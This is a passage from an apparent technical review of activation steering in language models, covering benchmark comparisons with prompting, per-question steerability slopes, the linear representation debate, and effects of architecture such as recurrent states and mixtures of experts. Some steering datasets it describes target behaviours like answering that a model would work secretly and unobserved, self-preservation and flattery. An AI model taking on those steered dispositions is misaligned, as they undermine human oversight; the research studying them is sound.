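| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

So trained vectors now beat prompting on the smallest and largest of these models, but not on Gemma 2 9B. The lead on Qwen is small, and Bao and colleagues tested only 100 concepts on it.

The vectors also reduced accuracy more than prompting did. On a short version of the GSM8K maths test, Qwen answered 97% of the questions correctly without steering, 93% with a steering prompt, 79% with PrOSV and 7% with a trained vector applied at every token. Prompting got more of the concept into these maths answers without losing quality, with a steering score of 1.47 against 1.08 for PrOSV. The prompts in this test were about 1,000 tokens long, and a change to four tokens seems to have less effect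 in a long prompt.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark can't be compared directly. LoRA scores about 0.64 on Gemma 2 2B in the original version, but 0.914 in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates answers of 64 tokens instead of 128 and uses different instructions. That difference is larger than most gaps between methods in the table.

Sparse autoencoders have partly recovered from their poor early results at steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects features by how strongly they affect the model's output, and nearly triples their AxBench score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabel the features using tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and get close to LoRA, though still below prompting. They drop features with little effect on the output, then keep only the 50 best matches between a feature and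 a label. Their result shows that some features steer well, but their task is easier than AxBench's, where the concept is chosen first and the method has to find a way to produce it.

The trade-off curves of Yang and colleagues compare methods more fully than a single score for each would. The study used 500 AxBench-style concepts on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, maths, instruction following, bias and truthfulness. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without larger side effects overall. Trained vectors generally had better curves than untrained ones. The study doesn't include PrOSV, and its summary of side effects depends on how losses in maths and fluency are weighted against each other. Still, it comes closest to comparing methods at equal quality, and its results favour prompting.

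Steering offers a wider range of control than prompting because a user can keep increasing its strength past the point where a prompt stops having more effect, if the extra damage is acceptable.

### Fifty behaviours

Most of AxBench's concepts are things a text can mention. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) studied which kinds of behaviour can be steered. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie, using a difference-of-means vector at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how well the answers showed each behaviour.

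| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth type, style and format, varied too much to summarise together. Steering worked well for double spacing but was often worse than a prompt at making the model write in capitals. Results within the other types also differed widely from their averages. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting, but raised the score for misaligned behaviour as a whole by only 2 points.

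As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength from 1 to 20, the behaviour score rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. In the simple model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the probability of the target concept never falls as strength increases. The two results are compatible because the model's result is about the next token, while Bas and Novak's judge rated whole answers and may have given a low score to an incoherent answer even if it was full of pirate words.

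Coherence and relevance to the question fell from the start as steering strength increased, and approached zero at high strengths. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, while relevance averaged 44.0 under steering and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages may exaggerate the damage from steering if they include strengths near 20, which nobody would choose after seeing the output. The behaviour scores in the table can understate the damage, since even a score of 90.8 for personality doesn't measure whether the answer was readable.

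### Are broad dispositions easier to steer?

Bas and Novak conclude that steering works for dispositions the model already has, such as being outgoing, and fails for facts and exact formats. A disposition can show in almost any sentence, so a constant push in one direction may be enough to produce it, while a biography or a formatting rule needs particular words in particular places.

The best test of the second half of this claim is SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* Its targets cover sentiment, personality and language, each specified at three levels of detail. For example, a sentiment target might be enthusiasm at the broad level, celebratory emphasis at the middle level, and the word "hooray" at the exact level. Scores run from 0 to 4 and again combine concept, instruction following and fluency. The table shows averages over all three kinds of target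 and three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompting, no examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS (trained vector) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Steering works about as well as prompting for broad aims but very poorly for exact wording. The decline is not steady, because the difference-of-means method does no worse at the intermediate level of detail than at the broad one. The kind of target matters much less than the level of detail. RePS, for example, had average scores of 2.48 for personality, 2.25 for language and 2.22 for sentiment.

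This also helps explain AxBench's results. Wu and colleagues note that their concept list misses higher-level ideas and leans towards particular tokens, which steering handles worst. AxBench is also harder because its concepts usually have nothing to do with the instruction, as when a recipe has to mention a bridge. SteerEval's questions belong to the same domain as the target, as when an answer about a party has to be more enthusiastic, and even unsteered models score about 1 on the broad level.

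A fair amount of evidence goes against the general rule, some of it from Bas and Novak's own paper. Personas and format cues reached the highest peaks in their test of different strengths, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. This is nearly the reverse of their main result, and they don't explain the difference.

Broad properties can be hard to steer. Braun and colleagues couldn't add toxicity without ruining the summaries, and when Panickssery and colleagues added their flattery vector, the probability of flattering answers fell slightly. Steering a broad property can apparently fail if training has pushed the model the other way, or if the vector doesn't capture the behaviour. Steering towards a narrow topic can work well, as it did for weddings in GPT-2 XL and London in Gemma 2 2B.

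The claim about facts has the weakest support. Llama 3.1 scored 89.1 for public figures when prompted, so it had enough information about them. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can't activate the right biographical knowledge. But layer 15 may have been the wrong place to steer, or one vector from 200 examples may have mostly captured a generic scientist. They tested only one layer of one model, and their score measures how well the model plays a person, not whether it states facts correctly.

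The limit on controlling exact wording seems to come from the usual vectors, not from activation steering in general. Training alone raised the score for exact wording from 0.13 to 1.31. Subramani and colleagues made GPT-2 reproduce whole sentences word for word by optimising a separate vector for each one. This doesn't help control style, but it shows that an edit to the activations can specify exact text. For a single word such as "hooray", it is simpler to add a bias to the word's logit, though SteerEval doesn't test this.

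## Why a steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Most results so far are averages over many prompts. A vector can raise the average while doing nothing on some prompts and pushing others the wrong way. To detect this, researchers need a measure that works for a single prompt. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that several later studies have adopted.

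### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues use multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with the choices (A) No and (B) Yes. If the vector is meant to make the model act as though nobody is watching, B is the wanted answer $y^+$ and A the unwanted one $y^-$. The measure starts from the difference between their logits at steering strength $\alpha$:

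$$m(\alpha)=\text{logit}(y^+)-\text{logit}(y^-)$$

At 0, the two answers are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the wanted answer over the other by about 2.7.

They compute $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope of the line is the steerability score. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, the score is

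$$s=\frac{\sum_\alpha \alpha\,m(\alpha)}{\sum_\alpha \alpha^2}=\frac17\sum_\alpha \alpha\,m(\alpha)$$

A score of 2 means that each unit of steering strength raises the logit difference by about 2. The score doesn't depend on the logit difference before steering, so a model that already prefers the wanted answer can still have a score of zero.

A straight line often fits the results for a single question poorly. In 13 of the datasets, the typical distance between the measured points and the line was often larger than the slope, which is the effect of one unit of steering strength. A score near zero can therefore come from a flat curve or from one that rises and then falls. Tan and colleagues still consider the slope a reasonable first approximation.

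### Inputs that move the wrong way

The formula is linear in $m$, so the slope of the average curve equals the average of the individual slopes, and positive and negative slopes cancel. If a researcher tests five questions at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope for each question is half the difference between its values at −1 and 1.

| Question | $m(-1)$ | $m(0)$ | $m(1)$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
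| 1 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |

On average, each unit of steering strength makes the wanted answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the other. But on two of the five questions, the vector makes the wanted answer less likely, and on question 5 it changes the model's answer from the wanted one to the unwanted one.

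Tan and colleagues found many questions on which a steering vector pushes the model away from the intended behavior, giving a negative slope. They call these questions anti-steerable. They tested 40 datasets on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using difference-of-means vectors from multiple-choice pairs. In several datasets, nearly half the questions had negative slopes. Some of these datasets split into two clusters, including the one on preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. A poor choice of layer didn't explain the failures, because when they repeated the layer search for the datasets with the worst scores, the best layer was the same for almost all of them.

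The answer letters explain part of the failure. Suppose a vector captures both the behaviour and the letter A. For each unit of steering strength, the behaviour part adds 1 to the logit difference between the wanted and unwanted answers, and the letter part adds 1.5 to the logit of A relative to B. The slope is then 2.5 when A is the wanted answer and −0.5 when B is. If each letter is the wanted answer on half the questions, the average slope is 1, but steering lowers the logit difference on the half where B is wanted.

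The slopes depended on which letter marked the target answer, even though Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters at random when building their vectors. One dataset was easier to steer towards B, another towards A, and many were easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". Correcting for the model's general preference for a letter doesn't help, because that shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. The letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

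In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would fix the problem. They built vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from seven kinds of prompt, using 36 of the datasets. The prompts differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first. All test questions had the same plain format.

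All seven kinds of prompt worked on average, and none was clearly best. Adding the vector at a strength of 1 moved 29 to 43% of the test samples in the direction opposite to the intended one, depending on the kind of prompt. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. It was around half for the six datasets that were hardest to steer, where some kinds of prompt made even the average worse.

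These percentages count a shift of −0.01 the same as a shift of −3, and many wrong-way shifts are probably too small to change which answer the model prefers, so the percentages don't mean that a third of the answers got worse. For the datasets near 50%, though, the vector is about as likely to shift the model the wrong way as the right way on any one question.

A new prompt can weaken a vector further. Tan and colleagues built vectors with a neutral system message and applied them to prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, for example "You believe you are being watched by humans." Behaviours that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, but the average slope fell. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts that produced similar behaviour without steering. This is a practical problem because people usually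 want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

### When the training pairs disagree

To find out why some datasets are harder to steer than others, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each training pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. Datasets with higher similarities tended to have larger steering effects and fewer samples that steering pushed in the wrong direction.

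The measurement uses cosine similarity to compare each pair's difference with the average difference. For example, if two pairs have differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32. In the second case, the steering vector, which is the average, captures the small component that the pairs share but misses most of the difference between the answers in each pair.

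They also projected the activations for wanted and unwanted answers onto the steering direction and measured how far the two groups were apart:

$$d'=\frac{|\mu^+-\mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of each group's projections and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. With averages of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With the same averages but standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Datasets with a high $d'$ were easier to steer.

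A longer account of this work appears in Braun's 2025 thesis, which became public in 2026. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* helps rule out too few examples as the reason a vector fails. In most of the 36 datasets, vectors from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. Braun used 250 pairs by default, so adding more of the same data would hardly have changed the direction.

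Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple to approximate behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. That would explain the disagreement, but Tan and colleagues suggest two other possible causes. A dataset might be of poor quality, or its label might cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. In the second case, averaging the directions for those behaviours would give a poor vector even if each direction worked well by itself.

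The cosine similarities describe how activations differ between the two answers, but steering depends on how the later layers respond to a change in activation. For a small $\alpha$, the slope on input $x$ is approximately $g(x)\cdot v$, where $g(x)$ is the derivative of the logit difference with respect to the steered activation. When this product is negative, steering moves the logit difference the wrong way. This is less common in practice when the training pairs agree, but their agreement doesn't guarantee that $g(x)$ points the same way for every input.

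### Can activations predict success?

If activation measurements reliably predict whether a steering vector will work, a researcher could discard a poor vector before generating any text. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* finds that the separation between positive and negative activations predicts success well. Bas and Novak find no such relationship across 50 behaviours, though the two studies differ in nearly every respect.

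| | *Signatures of Steerability* | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Layers | Many | Layer 15 only |
| Targets | 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety | 50 behaviours, from punctuation to public figures |
| Separation | Distance between averages relative to the spread | Raw difference between averages |
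| Success | Slope of the logit difference | GPT-4.1's rating of free-form answers |
| Pearson correlation | 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model | −0.045 |

The main predictor in *Signatures of Steerability* is a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The ratio divides the squared length of the steering vector by the sum of the variances of all coordinates within each group. Average cosine similarity, which is close to the measure used by Braun and colleagues, did almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

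Each data point is one dataset at one layer, so part of the correlation could arise because some layers are better than others. But across all models, the correlation was still 0.74 after adjusting for layer.

The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval around Bas and Novak's correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes anything near 0.7. A more likely reason is that Bas and Novak didn't divide the separation by the spread. Suppose the group averages are 4 apart for two behaviours, but each group's total variance is 2 for the first behaviour and 32 for the second. The raw separation is the same for both, but the signal-to-noise ratio is 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

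It's also unclear which predictor Bas and Novak correlated with steering success. They first describe it as the difference between activations, then as the difference between trait scores in the texts used to build the vectors. If they used the trait scores, their result is not evidence about separation in activation space.

The two definitions of success could matter just as much. A slope measures a change, whereas Bas and Novak averaged the ratings of steered answers without subtracting the ratings of unsteered ones. A model whose unsteered answers already sound extraverted will score well on extraversion even if the vector does nothing. Strong steering also ruins free-form answers, so a longer vector could increase the slope on a multiple-choice test while lowering the rating of free-form answers at the same multiplier.

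This points to a weakness in the positive result too. The multiplier applies to the raw steering vector, so a vector twice as long will have roughly twice the slope even if the model is no more sensitive to that direction. Vector length is also in the numerator of the SNR. Cosine similarity depends on length too. If all training differences have length $r$, their average cosine similarity with $v$ is exactly $\|v\|/r$, so a higher similarity means a longer vector.

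*Signatures of Steerability* partly addresses this by testing the numerator and denominator separately on the persona datasets. The full ratio predicted steerability better in five of the six models, so length doesn't fully explain the correlation. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would show how much of the correlation length explains.

Results from multiple-choice questions may also not carry over to free-form text or other tasks. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same vectors at the same strength to four open models in two settings, answering questionnaires about risk and performing risk-taking tasks. The directions that moved the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that moved the behaviour.

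Separation relative to spread seems to be a useful diagnostic for multiple-choice steering, and Bas and Novak's result doesn't refute that. There is much less reason to trust it for free-form writing. One could test this by computing the SNR for a set of behaviours and comparing it with the change in judge ratings, at steering strengths that keep the text coherent.

*Signatures of Steerability* also suggests why separation might predict success. In artificial data with one target direction hidden among many others, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. When separation was poor, the vector had mostly picked up something else. But this experiment assumes that the concept is a direction.

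In a real model, nobody knows the true direction for a concept. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used sparse autoencoder features as a substitute and tested 950 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the steering vector's top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. This could mean that steering vectors don't encode the concept, or that the autoencoder's features are a poor standard for judging them.

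### One vector for four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt tests two claims that Chris Olah set out in an update on Anthropic's interpretability research. The first is that a longer vector along a concept's direction represents more of the concept, and the second is that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

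Hewitt trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write a response with negative sentiment. This result is evidence against the claim that a vector's length represents the intensity of a behaviour, since a larger multiple should then have produced more of the same behaviour.

As evidence against the second claim, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer a model toward a different task, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. Both experiments used gradient descent to make suitable responses more likely, with a penalty based on KL divergence.

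Hewitt plausibly attributes these results to highly non-linear processing of the added vectors, but similar behaviour can occur even when the logits respond linearly. Suppose a text is equally likely to be about weddings, London or carrots, and two vectors change the topics' logits as follows.

| Topic | First vector | Second vector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings | +9 | −9 | 0 |
| London | −9 | +9 | 0 |
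| Carrots | +6 | +6 | +12 |

The first vector makes weddings 95% likely, and the second makes London 95% likely. Each also contains a weaker push towards carrots, which its stronger push masks. Adding the vectors cancels the strong pushes and combines the weak ones, which makes carrots more than 99.9% likely.

Something similar can happen as the strength rises. In the earlier example with "cold", "good" and "ecstatic", the most likely word changed twice, although the vector changed the logits linearly. With more options, one vector could favour several in turn. This would be harder to achieve across many different prompts and whole responses, so the example doesn't explain Hewitt's results. But it does mean we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the non-linearity is in the model's layers or only in the softmax.

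A vector that makes text negative at one strength may have an unrelated effect at another, and testing two vectors separately doesn't show what they will do together.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, so they may be unlike those that researchers normally use. Hewitt replies that there is no good definition of a natural steering vector, that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are also odd objects, and that trained vectors steer better than differences of means. The last point agrees with the AxBench results, but it concerns how well vectors steer, not what they represent. A difference of means at least summarises activations that the model produces on real text. Hewitt's vectors prove that some directions behave this way, but they don't show how common such directions are.

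### Basins in activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, offer a geometric explanation for why the same push can succeed on one input and fail on another. They take an activation $x$ and move it around a circle centred on the origin:

$$\gamma(\theta)=\|x\|\,(u\sin\theta+\hat x\cos\theta)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the direction of the activation and $u$ is the initial direction of movement. They run each point on the circle through several layers and measure how fast the output changes as $\theta$ increases. Where it changes slowly, the layers squeeze neighbouring activations together. Finlayson and colleagues call such a region a basin. Barriers, where a small step changes the output a lot, separate the basins.

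In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations from ordinary text sat in separate basins, while artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one. A classifier that used only the height of the barrier between two activations distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random natural pair above a random artificial one.

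On this account, a push that is too weak leaves an activation in its original basin, where later layers largely undo the change. A stronger push moves it over the barrier into the target basin, and one that is too strong can overshoot that basin. If one activation has to move by 3 to reach the target basin and another by 6, a fixed push of 4 works only for the first.

To test this, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese with a difference of means. The two languages use different scripts, so it is easy to tell from one token whether steering worked. English, Chinese and Greek activations fell into three distinct basins, with English occupying the largest region. For each token, the adaptive method searched in the steering direction for the deepest point of a neighbouring basin and set the strength so that the activation landed there. The table shows the share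 of next tokens that were Chinese, followed by the share that were clearly not Chinese. The rest, such as punctuation, were ambiguous.

| How they chose the strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, same for all tokens | 59.2% / 17.2% | 58.6% / 18.7% |
| Tuned, same for all tokens | 68.1% / 11.2% | 74.8% / 8.2% |
| Adaptive, from the basins | 69.1% / 10.6% | 77.9% / 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% / 4.4% | 82.4% / 3.9% |

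The adaptive method needs no tuning and does slightly better than a tuned fixed strength, adding 1 percentage point of Chinese tokens on Wikipedia and 3 on other text. Tuning the fixed strength adds 9 and 16. Choosing the best strength for each token (last row) removes about three quarters of the untuned failures on Wikipedia, so most of these failures came from the wrong strength, not a useless direction. The rest were mainly partial words that the model completed in English at any strength.

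This test covers only the next token, and language may be easier to separate than sentiment or style. Basins also explain failures better than reversals, where steering has the opposite of the intended effect, because an activation that stays in its old basin should give roughly the unsteered output. Basins could explain reversals only if the steering vector pushed some activations into a different basin. They could also explain Hewitt's first experiment if a single line crossed four basins, but neither study tests this.

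### The case for linear directions

The best defence of linear directions is that many useful concepts have one that works within a limited range of strengths. This is a weaker claim than saying that every concept has a direction that works at any strength. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear but objects to relying on linearity in general.

Successful steering at low strength is weak evidence even for this narrower claim, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. The sentiment experiments by Tigges and colleagues are better evidence, because a direction found in template reviews also tracked sentiment in web text. The results on separation also support the claim, because there would be little reason to expect steering to work best where the training pairs agree on a direction if concepts were never directions.

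Single neurons, which write to the residual stream along fixed directions as steering vectors do, provide some indirect evidence that many of the directions a model itself uses have a fairly consistent meaning across later layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

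A failed steering vector may also have a good direction and only the wrong strength, as in the Chinese experiment. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, gives another example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited the weights of a small Qwen model to stop it from repeating itself in maths problems. ZhiW shows that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction $v$, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation:

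$$h\leftarrow h+(w\cdot h)\,v$$

Training the vector $w$, which sets the steering strength, improved the results further. This form of steering could in principle correct inputs that would otherwise be steered the wrong way, because $w\cdot h$ can be positive for some activations and negative for others. It would work only if the inputs that need the opposite push can be identified from their activations.

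The curved responses that Tan and colleagues measured are harder to reconcile with linear directions than Hewitt's vectors are. Tan and colleagues used ordinary difference-of-means vectors at moderate strengths, so the objection about unnatural vectors doesn't apply. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* makes both the strength and the direction of steering depend on the activation. In a toy classification task, this did better than a fixed vector when steering required a complex change, but it needed more data when the change was simple.

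## How architecture and model size affect steering

The same steering method can work well on one model and barely affect another. Five design features could plausibly cause such differences, though few experiments isolate any of them.

| Feature | Why it could matter | Tests with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | Later layers can amplify, alter or remove an added vector | Only in models that also differ in other ways |
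| Scale of the residual stream | The same vector turns a longer stream less | A series of Qwen3 models, with and without scaling |
| Placement of normalisation | It decides whether a block responds to a vector's length or only to its direction | None that varies it alone |
| Attention or a recurrent state | It decides how a change at one token reaches later ones | One pair of models with the same training data |
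| Mixture of experts | A vector can change which parts of the network process a token | Experiments that hold this choice fixed |

### Matching the strength to the model

Because of the final normalisation, an added vector's direct effect depends on how far it turns the residual stream. A vector of length 20 at right angles to the stream turns it by 22 degrees if the stream has length 50, but by only 6 degrees if it has length 200. Someone who used the same vector length on two models with these stream lengths might wrongly conclude that the second was harder to steer.

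Real models differ by much more than this. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, recorded the largest single activation in 27 versions of open models as they read 5,000 texts. It was nearly 700,000 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and below 1,000 in the Qwen3.5 model of the same size. These are peaks, not typical activation lengths, so they can't be used to choose a steering strength, but they are a good reason not to copy a strength from one model family to another.

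The usual remedy is to set the strength as a fraction $c$ of the stream's length:

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

With $c=0.4$, the vector in the example turns both streams by 22 degrees.

An unscaled difference of means partly corrects for differences in activation size between models. If one model's activations were all ten times as large as another's, its steering vector would also be ten times as long, and the same $\alpha$ would have the same relative effect. The correction is incomplete because the vector's length relative to the stream's also varies between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, with no clear relation to model size.

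Scaling by the norm also has a weakness, because a few extreme activations can make up most of the norm. If a stream has 4,096 numbers, one of them 1,000 and the rest 1, its norm is about 1,002. A steering vector with a tenth of that norm, spread evenly over the ordinary numbers, adds about 1.6 to each, more than their original value of 1.

Models can also respond differently to vectors of equal length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) took vectors that each make a model perform a simple word task and compared them with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the correct vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and the four comparison vectors scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the correct vector scored 0.54, but three of the comparison vectors scored 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector scored 0.18, so Qwen did not respond equally to every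 vector, but the effect was much less specific to the intended direction than in Llama.

### Layers and normalisation

Layer 15 may be halfway through one model and near the end of another, so researchers usually compare layers by relative depth, but this isn't enough to make results consistent across models. When Wu, Zhao and Chen steered five Qwen3 models at two thirds of their depth, using a vector with the same norm as the residual stream, the share of concepts that passed their checks went from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.25 and back to 0.50 as the models got larger. When they chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and tested on others, the share stayed between 0.71 and 1.00. All five models did best at about 80% of their depth.

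That is much later than the early and middle layers that worked best for ActAdd and CAA. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) also found that late layers worked best. To make Gemma 2 2B answer "Paris" where the answer should be London, Billa had to steer at layer 22 of 26, and steering at layer 13 had no effect. In OLMo 2 1B, layer 13 of 16 worked and layer 8 did not. In general, steering worked best at the layers where the logit lens already gave the right answer, which in four model families happened only in about the last quarter of the network.

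This probably depends more on the kind of target than on the architecture. Both studies measured the probability of particular words, which a vector near the top of the network can raise almost directly, much like a logit bias. For broader behaviours such as honesty, Hao and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 of 80 in the 70B version.

Where a model normalises should matter most when steering is strong. OLMo 2 normalises each block's output, not its input, so a long steering vector enters the block at full length, and its length, as well as its direction, could affect the block's response. The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream after each addition, which would rescale the steering vector each time. Billa's result shows that steering can work in OLMo 2, but we can learn little about normalisation by comparing it with Gemma,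 because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Attention and recurrent states

Where a transformer uses attention to look up earlier tokens, a recurrent model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, which it updates at each token. In Mamba, the best-known recent design of this kind, the update has roughly the form

$$s_t = A_t\,s_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $x_t$ is the new input, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on that input. Mamba belongs to a class called state-space models. It also has a residual stream, so difference-of-means steering works on it without modification. But the state offers a second target. A vector added to it once persists, shrinking at each step by a factor that $A_t$ sets. At a factor of 0.99, 90% of it is left after ten tokens, and at 0.9 only 35%.

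The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), which compared a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights to BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion. Both models were trained on SlimPajama, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat data. They then applied CAA with its original multiple-choice questions at strengths from −3 to 3. They did not rescale the vectors to equal length because the two models' activations differ so much in size that vectors of equal length would not have equal effects.

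Both models responded moderately. The largest change in Mamba was 0.15, in the probability of answers showing a self-preservation instinct. In BTLM, it was 0.2, for answers that made things up. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM for many of the seven behaviours, and neither model responded much to the flattery vector. Paulo and colleagues had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer, but this result is slight evidence of the opposite. However, they report only the result from the best layer at each strength, which exaggerates the effects and gives a model with more layers more chances to show a large one.

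They also compared RWKV-v5, a recurrent model with 7 billion weights, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Steering had larger but more erratic effects on Llama than on RWKV, and increasing the strength sometimes reduced the effect on Llama. This comparison is much less controlled, because the two models were trained on different data.

The researchers also steered the state by adding the difference between the average states for the two kinds of answer. This changed the answers in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with ordinary activation steering usually had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but always less than the sum of the two, probably because changing the activations already changes the state. They also asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added a state vector only once, at the last token before the reply. A vector for French minus English produced a story in French, and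 one for hate minus love produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs. These are single examples, but they suggest that one edit to a recurrent state can influence a whole text.

In newer work on state-space models, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to raise accuracy on benchmarks rather than control sentiment or topic. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, they looked for a layer through which too much information has to pass and settled on layer 20. They then set each of its most variable activations to zero in turn to measure how much the model's predictions worsened. During generation, they multiply the 435 most important activations by 5 and another 155 by 2. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

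Some of the paper's figures are hard to believe or reconcile. It reports a 17.5% gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but one of its tables gives the same accuracy, 72.5%, with and without steering. It also reports that the unsteered 130-million-weight model scores 100% on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, with the inputs cut to 256 tokens. Even if the gains are real, multiplying activations by a constant doesn't target any particular property of the text, so the result doesn't help answer whether state-space models are easier or harder to steer towards a given kind of text.

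### Mixtures of experts

Many recent large models replace each feed-forward block with a set of parallel blocks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. The router is a matrix $R$, so a vector added to its input changes the scores by a fixed amount:

$$R(h+\alpha v)=Rh+\alpha Rv$$

Suppose three experts have scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, and the model uses the top two. If the steering vector lowers the second score by 0.2 and raises the third by 0.1, the third expert replaces the second. The token then goes through different weights, a change the researcher did not account for when computing the steering vector.

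*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested whether steering works less well when it changes the model's routing, meaning which experts the model uses. Steering methods designed for ordinary models worked poorly on Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, but recovered much of their effect when the researchers forced the model to use the same experts as without steering. This is good evidence that changes in routing caused much of the failure, because the steering itself stayed the same.

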